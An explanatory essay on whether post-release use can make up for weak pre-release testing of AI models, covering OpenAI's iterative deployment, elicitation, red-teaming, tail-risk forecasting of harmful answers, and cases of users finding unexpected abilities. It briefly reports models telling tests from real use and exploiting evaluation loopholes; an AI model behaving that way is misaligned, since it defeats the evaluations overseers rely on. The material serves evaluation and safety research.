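# Relying on users to find an AI model's hidden capabilities after release

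## What does it mean to treat release as part of testing?

Companies that build large AI models test what a model can do and how it behaves before the public can use it. This pre-release evaluation helps a company decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. The testing is never complete, because a language model learns from an enormous body of text, its developer does not choose its abilities one by one, and a small team working to a deadline cannot try everything the public will try.

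OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has built a policy around this limit. Under the policy, called iterative deployment, a developer releases models in steps and uses what it learns from each release to make the next one safer. A stronger claim is that weak testing before release may matter little for most kinds of harm, because millions of users will soon find whatever the testers missed and the developer can then respond. On that view, poor tests are a serious problem only where harm would be fast or irreversible.

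### One model, two results

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can find a security flaw in a certain program. A tester pastes in the code, asks where the flaw is, and gets a confident wrong answer, so the developer records a failure. After release, a user gives the same model a tool for running code, so it can check its guesses, and the model finds the flaw within a hundred tries.

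Repeated tries can produce such a reversal. If the model with its tool has a 2 percent chance of success on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18 percent for ten tries and 87 percent for a hundred. The model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, stay the same throughout.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The tester's single question was an example of under-elicitation, which is testing that understates a model's ability because it doesn't draw all of it out. The model's ability to find the flaw was a hidden capability, meaning one its developer did not know of at release. Post-release discovery is when people using the released model find such a capability.

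The example is invented, but the conditions for it are real. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models use more computing power while they work out an answer. It also reports that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. More attempts and better tools would not necessarily solve that second problem.

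Developers know that their tests fall short. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling severe risks, tells testers to use a model's strongest settings, the best supporting software available and a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request. It still treats any one-time attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, objected in its review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the whole point of such tests is to find an upper bound. A developer could get one by adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much more capability a better effort would have revealed. In the framework, OpenAI promises to account for the uncertainty but, as the review points out, mentions no buffer.

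The possible responses to a discovery depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor, change or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can copy, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it.

Two delays then make up the exposure window, the period in which the capability can do harm unchecked. The detection lag runs from release until someone able to act learns of the capability, and the response lag runs from then until that party blocks or withdraws it. If a user of a hosted model finds the flaw-hunting ability on day ten, and the developer hears of it on day twelve and blocks it on day fifteen, the detection lag is twelve days, the response lag three and the exposure window fifteen. A developer can also limit how many people have the model during that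 window through staged release, which means giving a small group access first and widening access as evidence comes in.

### How OpenAI arrived at iterative deployment

The ability to withdraw access was part of OpenAI's reasoning from its first commercial product. OpenAI (2020) announced an API, which lets outside programmers send text to a model on the company's servers and get text back. The company gave three reasons for not publishing the underlying models, which belonged to the GPT-3 family. Two were revenue and the cost of running such large models. The third was that nobody could predict all the uses people would find, and an API let the company adjust access if some proved harmful.

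OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) was the first long statement of what release had taught, and it followed two years of running the API. In it, Miles Brundage and seven colleagues wrote that deployment had enriched their understanding "far more than would have been possible through research alone". Their main example was a wrong guess about influence operations, the misuse that had worried the company most. People running earlier campaigns had written long misleading texts by hand, so the company capped the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on violations of its rules, and the team came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater risk. Meanwhile, the company had stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical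 products and acting out racist fantasies.

This is a company's account of its own record, and it covers only the misuse the company caught. Brundage and colleagues ask what incidents they might still be failing to detect. The surprises were also mostly about what people wanted to do with the models. Learning that GPT-3 could write spam did not require two years of deployment. The lessons are good evidence that a laboratory is bad at predicting how people will use a model, but much weaker evidence that users uncover abilities the laboratory had missed.

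*Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails*, a Washington Post report by De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku (2023), quotes Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded Anthropic, a rival developer. At a conference that February, Amodei recalled that while training GPT-3, OpenAI had found abilities it had not expected, such as speaking Italian and writing Python code. The company learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that the model could also build websites in JavaScript. "You have to deploy it to a million people", Amodei said, before some of a model's abilities come to light.

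The million was a figure of speech, not a measurement. Amodei didn't mean the remark to be reassuring, and he went on to say that a developer might make a model that is very good at cyberattacks and not know it.

By the spring of 2023 the idea had become general policy. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) said that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and called learning from real use a critical part of making safer systems over time. It also said that the company could monitor misuse and act on it because it offered its strongest models through its own services. OpenAI presented release as an addition to testing rather than a replacement for it, and said it had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and public release.

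OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, gave a theoretical justification for the policy. It describes two possible paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. On a "discontinuous" path, AGI arrives in one jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. Developers can then learn little from today's models except by using them to rehearse for AGI, so they treat these models with more caution than their power seems to call for. On a "continuous" path, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI had come to believe in the continuous path, where, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

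Whether release works well as part of testing depends largely on how similar successive models are. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and doubted that OpenAI's models would keep to that pattern. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the policy for the models of the time but expected sudden shifts after which old precautions would stop working. He considered it a good policy only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop. OpenAI similarly said that it might restrict a future model to secure settings or trusted users if the model's risks outweighed its benefits.

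### The dispute over GPT-2

The 2025 document cited GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full in 2019, as its example of caution from the discontinuous era. Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected publicly, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He added that none of the caution had rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly.

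OpenAI's earlier documents support Brundage's account. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the risk of fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing as the reason for withholding the model. It called the decision an experiment that might prove wrong and did not cite any sudden leap. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported what OpenAI had learned from the smaller versions, including that software for detecting machine-written text was right only about 90 to 95 percent of the time, while a useful detector would probably need to be right 99.9 percent of the time. In a comment to a US government agency a year before the disputed document, OpenAI (2024) described GPT-2 as a staged release and said that the absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full weights. Brundage co-wrote the 2019 announcement, so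 he had first-hand knowledge of the decision but also a reputation to defend.

OpenAI seems to have changed the passage soon after publishing it. In the version thezvi quoted, the caution was "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. The later version replaces that word with "outsized" and adds that OpenAI "initially" withheld GPT-2. The company's chief executive has since moved closer to Brundage's view. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) credits the nervousness about GPT-2 with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, though he still calls that nervousness "a misplaced worry".

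The interpretation of the 2019 GPT-2 release affects what iterative deployment means. If the release was an example of iterative deployment, the policy includes holding a model back until evidence from a smaller release comes in. If it was a mistake that iterative deployment corrected, the policy leans towards releasing first. Brundage feared the second reading. He wrote that it would set up a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could delay a release, and called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

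### The comparison with drug trials

Other critics reject the policy outright, usually by comparing it with medicine. Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, made this comparison in The Hill's *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, after Sam Altman had praised "gradual iterative deployment" at a conference for software developers in 2023. Mizrahi imagined a drug company saying the same about a drug it knew to be unsafe. He argued that no one would accept this, because drug makers must show that a product is safe and effective before they sell it, in controlled trials on volunteers who have given informed consent. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, had made a similar complaint about Bing in The Day, saying that the companies were using the public as experimental subjects.

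A natural reply draws on material in Mizrahi's own article. After a drug is approved, researchers run a further phase of trials to study its effects in a larger population and over a longer time, because a trial of ordinary size misses rare effects. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74 percent chance that nobody in a trial of 3,000 people will suffer it, but among a million patients about a hundred will. Similarly, testing before release may miss a hidden capability that appears only in response to an unusual prompt, while a much larger group of users is more likely to find it.

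The reply refutes the idea that proper testing would make surveillance after release unnecessary. It also weakens Mizrahi's parody, which is about a drug with known faults, whereas the argument about hidden capabilities is about faults that nobody has found yet. But it doesn't justify weak trials. Regulators monitor a drug after release in addition to requiring it to pass a demanding test first, and no one proposes to relax that test because of the monitoring.

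The objection about consent is harder to answer. A patient who takes a new drug bears most of the risk and can refuse the drug, but a stranger can use a chatbot to empty the bank account of someone who may never have used one. Drug side effects also occur by chance, whereas some users deliberately look for a model's dangerous abilities and have good reason to hide what they find.

### The argument in four premises

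The claim that users will make up for weak testing rests on four premises:

1. Users find a model's hidden capabilities quickly after release.
2. News of the discovery reaches someone who can act on it.
3. That party can correct the model, by blocking the capability or withdrawing access.
4. The harm done in the meantime is bearable.

From these it follows that under-elicitation before release matters only where harm is fast or irreversible.

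The detection lag is short if users find a capability quickly and the developer soon hears about it, and the response lag is short if the developer can correct the model. Whether the harm is bearable then depends on what happens during the exposure window. If a capability does a steady amount of harm h each day and the window lasts W days, missing it before release leads to h × W of harm, so shortening the window reduces the total. The formula fails when a single use can do all the harm, because a fix on day fifteen can't prevent harm that was completed on day one.

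The argument also works only if "irreversible" means losses too large for a society to absorb or make up for. In a strict sense, almost every harm is irreversible for somebody, since even a fraud victim may never get the money back, and the exception would then cover almost every harm.

Support for the separate premises is easy to find. Amodei's remark supports the premise that users will discover hidden capabilities. Commenting on an earlier version of OpenAI's framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi likewise wrote that no small team, however skilled, can draw out a model's full abilities the way "the internet inevitably will after deployment". Neither says how soon users will find these abilities, and thezvi took the point as a reason for stricter testing, with danger thresholds low enough to allow for what outsiders would later add.

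OpenAI has repeatedly claimed that it can notice misuse and act on it, but it has made this claim only about hosted models. In a 2024 comment, OpenAI said it had studied and reduced risks it discovered after release, often in ways that would have been impossible if it had published the model's weights. For the same reason, thezvi argues that a developer who keeps control of a model can responsibly be much bolder in releasing it.

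Fewer people have defended the premise that the harm in between is bearable. The clearest statement of it, and the closest thing in print to the whole argument, is a single sentence by AI Lab Watch, which rates biological, chemical and cyber misuse as fairly low-stakes, at least for models that a developer can withdraw, because "probably small-scale misuse will happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse". But this is a tentative remark made in passing, in a review that finds OpenAI's framework "totally inadequate" and asks for a safety buffer on its tests. A speaker in the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* warned that if a developer finds one day that its model is doing serious damage, it "might be a bit too late" to act.

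The closest match to the argument's conclusion is a rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The company prepares dedicated tests and safeguards in advance for risks that meet five criteria. One is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", and another is that it be severe, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rule sorts risks by whether a remedy would still help after the harm has happened, which is the distinction the argument needs. It does not imply that poor testing is harmless for other risks. The framework also states that new kinds of severe risk may require strong safeguards against harms that have never occurred, and past deployments can teach little about those.

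OpenAI has not made the full argument, and neither have Amodei, AI Lab Watch or thezvi, though thezvi has examined the sorting rule most closely. Thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that the rule makes sense for harms that people can deal with after they start, but that it was also used to drop AI-driven persuasion from the list, even though persuasion could easily prove impossible to undo or stop once under way. A developer can make this mistake even with a capability it knows about, and it cannot sort a hidden one at all. The undetected ability to carry out cyberattacks that worried Amodei would belong among the dangerous exceptions, but the developer would not know to put it there.

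## Why might users find what testers missed?

### The arithmetic of scale

The simplest reason is that users send a model far more requests than testers do. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million requests on average, and its developer tries 1,000 requests of the kind users will send. The chance that the behaviour appears at least once in the tests is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1 percent. In a billion requests after release, it should appear about 1,000 times.

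If a tester sees no events in n independent trials, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the event's rate. If the event has probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 1,000, which would still allow three million occurrences in a billion uses. The developer would need three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million.

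Drug companies use the same rule for some side effects that people report only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, says that regulatory guidance calls for this and advises against estimating frequency from the number of reports. The review adds that the rule can make an effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. A bound from a small trial mostly reflects the trial's size, and the same is true of a small test of an AI model.

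A short test can miss a failure even when the tester asks the right question. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may produce a refusal on most tries and a harmful answer on a few. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B picked the most likely word at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. The figures for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, were 0.3 and 17.9 percent. The higher figures may be somewhat inflated, because an automated judge graded the answers, and wrongly marking even one of the 10,000 as harmful would count as a failure.

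These were failures to refuse, but the same arithmetic applies to a model that only occasionally succeeds at a hard task. If users send a million relevant requests a day, a one-in-a-million behaviour should occur about once a day, which supports the premise that users find things quickly. But if only one in a hundred people who see the behaviour recognise it, the first recognition will take about a hundred days, and by then the behaviour will have occurred about a hundred times.

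### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

If users differed from testers only in the number of requests they make, a developer might be able to predict rare failures without waiting for users to run into them. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic at the time, developed a method for doing this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

Jones and colleagues first estimate each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to that query will show the behaviour. This gives more information than an ordinary test, which records only whether one answer showed it. For example, two queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in a thousand would both usually pass an ordinary test.

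A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it elicits a given behavior, and the queries with the highest probabilities often carry most of the risk. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Q(1,000) is then roughly the highest elicitation probability a developer should expect among 1,000 queries, and Q(100,000) is the highest among 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries gives a direct estimate of Q(1,000) but not of Q(100,000).

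Jones and colleagues extrapolate to get the second. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, allows three shapes for the top end of such scores. They assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n then gives the score of the worst query in n, which is −(log n + b)/a.

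If the highest elicitation probability among a set of queries is written as a power of ten, the size of the exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose, as an invented example, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases shrink it to about 2.7 and then to 1.8, so the most effective of 100,000 queries should draw out the behaviour about 1.7 percent of the time, or once in sixty tries.

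Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts were that close, but the average error was about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low, and so understated the risk, 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time.

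A model can also be risky when each individual query is unlikely to elicit a failure. If the queries have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of eliciting one, and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance, this is about 63 percent.

All of this assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of requests in the same proportions. Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could get a matching sample from past usage or a small beta test, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt their queries to the model and that people use new models in new settings. They also never forecast for a deployment more than a thousand times larger than the test, whereas going from a thousand tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase.

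Even test prompts that match the mix users send may not be enough. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability, across all the prompts, that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low, although it extended only from 250 prompts to 2,050 and both sets came from the same collection. This can happen when a small sample contains no examples of a rare but risky kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's responses to common inputs carry little information about its responses to rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common ones can predict the rest.

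Other work also shows that test results depend heavily on the mix of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompts. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

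A more basic difficulty with hidden capabilities is that the forecaster has to name the behaviour first. Jones and colleagues knew which answer they were looking for, down to a keyword. A developer can't estimate the elicitation probability of an ability it hasn't thought of.

### What users bring besides numbers

Users may find a capability that testers missed because they know things that testers don't. Suppose a model can diagnose faults in the control software of an old factory machine, but only if the user describes the fault in the terms that the machine's engineers use. A tester who doesn't know those terms could send ten million requests and see no sign of the ability. If ten of the model's million users are such engineers, one of them may discover it in an afternoon. The developer could not have foreseen this by applying the rule of three, which bounds the failure rate only for the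 kind of request the tester sent.

Malicious users also vary, so a single test setup can't represent all of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to allow for this when it tests models. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists three ways these users differ: their skill at getting more out of a model, their knowledge of the subject, and the computing power they can afford.

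Some users also let a model work for longer than a tester would. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, because every token costs money. AISI describes choosing a cap as a trade-off between understating the model's ability and paying for unproductive work. It measured how far seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 could get through two simulated cyberattacks, one of them a 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the person running the model. AISI later gave models large token budgets in other fields, including software engineering, mathematics and healthcare, and found that fixed caps can systematically understate ability, especially in newer models.

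People also keep inventing better ways to use models that are already available. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the techniques of the time, from prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning to programs that let a model search the web. It compared them by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computing power it would take to train a model that reached the same score without the technique.

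One technique was to have a second model, a verifier, rate 100 candidate solutions to a maths problem and submit the one it rated highest. A model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier outscored a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. Training the larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute, so adding the verifier was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Step-by-step reasoning was worth more than a ninefold increase on many benchmarks, and teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine was worth more than a twentyfold increase on some. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Any extra training they needed typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, so many people who could never afford to build a large model could use them.

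The estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the inventors of a technique may have chosen benchmarks on which it did well. Many of the gains were also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure but more in the overall pattern. They suggested that developers add a safety buffer to their test results to allow for later techniques.

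More recently, models have begun to produce such techniques for one another. One example is scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting up a task, supplying tools or checking answers. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested scaffolds on reasoning about what other people believe. On the GPT Codex platform, scaffolds built by stronger models raised scores by 0.31, compared with 0.17 for scaffolds that the tested model built for itself. The best scaffolds partly exploited regularities in the tests, so the gains may not carry over to other work. Still, the result suggests that an old model can become more capable, with no change to its weights, when a stronger one comes out.

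Some capabilities depend on techniques invented after release, which weakens the claim that users find capabilities quickly. If nobody invents the technique for eighteen months, the detection lag is at least eighteen months. The capability can do no harm during that time, but once someone publishes the technique, an attacker can read about it on the same day as the developer.

### Has the gap narrowed?

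The techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed may matter less now because developers have built many of them into their models. They increasingly train models to use tools and work through long tasks, so users have less to add.

The best evidence for this comes from machine-learning engineering, where a model must build a program that learns from data. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared four elaborate scaffolds with a single plain session in which the model could read and write files and run commands. Each setup had the same hardware and time limit. With every frontier model tested, the plain session matched or beat the elaborate scaffolds. Only the smaller Gemma 4 31B seemed to do better with one of the scaffolds, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

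METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar result with commercial tools. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools with METR's default scaffolds. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did not complete longer tasks with the commercial tools than with the scaffolds.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a much larger effect on general assistant tasks, such as browsing the web and reading files. Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results contradicted this. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points across three scaffolds when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were included. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode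 and gave the baseline scaffold different tools from the other two, so part of the gap may come from handicaps that a careful tester would remove.

The type of task probably explains some of the disagreement. Developers can easily train a model on engineering problems that a computer can score, so a scaffold has less ability left to draw out there than on web errands, which are messier. Basic tools still matter a great deal in engineering, though. Brilliantov and colleagues found that letting a model run its own code, instead of only writing a solution for another program to run, had by far the largest effect of anything they measured. A tester who doesn't let a strong model run its code will badly underestimate it.

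Clever scaffolding therefore seems to add less than it once did, at least for strong models on coding tasks. However, AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from extra computing time. None of the scaffold studies compared a developer's own testers with the public, so they give only indirect evidence about how much users will find.

### What testers can do that users cannot

Testers also have some advantages over users. They can work with a version of the model that rarely refuses, as OpenAI's framework calls for, while users of a hosted model first have to get past its refusals. Testers can also train the model further on the dangerous task, which may bring out abilities that prompting alone does not.

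A developer can estimate the probability of rare harmful answers from fewer samples by altering the model's internal activity. Angell and colleagues did this to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change by weighting each answer according to how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have about a 5 percent chance of containing any harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's inner workings, which users of a hosted model don't have. It also requires the tester to know what a harmful answer looks like.

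Developers can also hire experts and have them spend weeks on a single question, but in practice that effort is often limited. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study of task length, and did less for the others.

To judge whether testing is enough, AI safety researcher Josh Clymer proposes comparing the labour and skill of a red team (testers who play the part of attackers) with those of the people it stands in for. A red team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and its members would probably be more skilled. If such a team can't get dangerous help from the model, a lone terrorist probably can't either. But the team couldn't match the combined labour and skill of everyone who experiments with models, and Clymer doubts that a developer could find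 a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community.

On this reasoning, a good red team may give better evidence than months of public use about what a lone attacker could do, but the public is more likely to find the limits of what the model can do. A red team's results are less reassuring about organised attackers, such as a government's hacking unit, which might have as many people and as much skill as the red team.

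Clymer's comparison is simplest for a fixed deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay the same. In a changing deployment, people keep publishing better ways to train and scaffold models, which both a lone attacker and the red team can copy. Clymer therefore suggests that developers treat a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeat their tests as methods improve. If a new round reveals a dangerous ability, the developer can respond, as long as the model has stayed secure on the developer's servers.

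When users publish a technique, the red team can try it in the next round of testing, but it can't copy a technique that an attacker invents and keeps secret. The time between rounds also matters. If a developer tests every six months and someone publishes a powerful new scaffold a week after a round ends, the developer may not learn how the scaffold affects its model for almost six months, unless a user reports it first.

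## How quickly have users found hidden capabilities?

Checking whether users find hidden capabilities quickly requires knowing, for each known case, when people got access to the model and when someone first reported the capability. It also helps to know who reported it and whether the developer already knew about it.

The argument for relying on users concerns abilities that the developer's tests missed or underrated, so a record of users' discoveries should leave out surprising new uses of known abilities. For example, if a developer already knows that its model translates French well, a user who has it translate a diary hasn't found a hidden capability.

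### Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3

OpenAI gave outside programmers access to GPT-3 through an API in June 2020. Its paper on the model had reported that GPT-3 failed most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication. In July, users found that they could get GPT-3 to solve these problems by setting up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time, according to *Inner Monologue*, a history of the technique by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Some were using the API, and others were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3.

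Gwern explains the gain with a toy model. If a problem takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability P, it solves the whole problem with probability Pⁿ. With five steps, raising P from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of solving the problem from about 59 to 95 percent. Writing the steps out makes each one easier, and a small gain per step becomes a large gain overall. Gwern also speculates that GPT-3 had no working memory except the text it had already written, so when it answered immediately it had nowhere to keep intermediate results.

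Early users had trouble getting GPT-3 to solve a problem by splitting it into parts. The post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes using this technique in AI Dungeon to add up a list of numbers. Its author almost quit several times while looking for working prompts. One reader pasted the same opening question into the game, got a useless answer and asked for a tutorial. The author replied that the reader might have given up too soon.

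The main academic paper on the technique appeared in January 2022. In the paper's published version, Google's PaLM model solved 57 percent of school maths problems with step-by-step prompting, up from 18 percent without it. PaLM was later and larger than GPT-3, so these figures do not measure what the 2020 tests missed, but they show how much a change of prompt can improve a model's results.

In the note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper, and suggests that reliable evaluation before public release may be impossible. That count leaves out the players who found the technique in 2020. Discovery took about a month if it means the first public sighting, but more than a year and a half if it means that researchers generally understood the technique. Gwern lists several groups that rediscovered it in between. Neither Matuschak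 nor Gwern says when OpenAI noticed it.

This is still the clearest case of a developer testing an ability and underrating it. The clearest admission by a developer that it did not know about an ability also concerns GPT-3. Amodei recalled that OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that the model could build websites.

### Two discoveries about chess

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on Monday, 18 September 2023. By the early hours of Tuesday, UTC, one user had reported that it played chess at a rating of about 1800, better than roughly four in five players on the chess site Lichess. By then, a second user had reproduced the result and posted games in which the model beat a chess program. The first user had previously reported that GPT models could not play chess.

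*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes how to get the model to play chess. The user gives it the written record of a game so far, under a heading that names two famous grandmasters as the players, and asks it to continue the text. Most games that people post online are good, so a likely next move is usually a good one. Carlini saw no illegal moves in several thousand.

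Carlini also gave the model chess puzzles in two forms, one with the moves that had actually led to the position and one with a legal but absurd series of moves that led to the same position. The model solved only about half as many puzzles when given the absurd moves. A tester who happened to use those would have badly underrated the model's ability.

Carlini doesn't say whether OpenAI knew about the model's chess ability. Some onlookers guessed that the company had trained it on chess deliberately, in which case only the public was unaware of the ability.

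Users took longer to discover ChatGPT's chess ability. After its release in November 2022, people shared funny videos of it making illegal moves, and many viewers concluded that it did not know the rules. Someone later posted a better prompt in an online comment, and it was circulating by about the spring of 2023. The player started with a special instruction and then sent the full record of the game with every turn. With this prompt, ChatGPT checkmated the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish in 22 moves. With an ordinary conversational prompt against the same opponent, by move 14 it could not produce a legal move.

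These were single games, and ChatGPT remained a much weaker player than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. But finding the ability took months instead of a day, even though far more people had tried. When thousands of users all make the same mistake, a model can appear to lack an ability it has, and the videos probably discouraged some people from looking further.

### Ciphers, a conjecture and an author's name

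In the autumn of 2026, amateurs began to solve historical ciphers with general-purpose models. Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026) reported on 21 September that a developer, Prinz, had used OpenAI's model to decode a German radio message and match it to naval records from 1918. Carter Church, an AI engineer, then solved a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* (Tyson, 2026) reported that Church supplied only one image and one prompt.

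Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. The list is unusually good evidence because it existed beforehand, so it records failures as well as successes. In the AFP report, which The Straits Times ran as *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), Tomokiyo says that some hard problems remain and may stay unsolved for years because models have too little related material to work with.

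The solutions look more like a new use than an underrated ability. Traditional methods can break many such ciphers, but they take weeks of work, and historians usually have higher priorities. Church said that AI mostly brings "persistence". Researchers were already building AI systems to break such ciphers. Testing older models on the same ciphers would be more informative, because if they succeeded, users had overlooked the ability for longer, but the news reports don't describe such a comparison.

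The Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that took its modern form in 1939, fell to an AI model in July 2026. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one set of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. On 20 July Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the company had launched for general use on 9 June:

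F(x, y, z) = ((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0), so you can't tell from the result alone which point it came from. A patient reader can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published a computer-checked verification, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated the same day as the announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example was very quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

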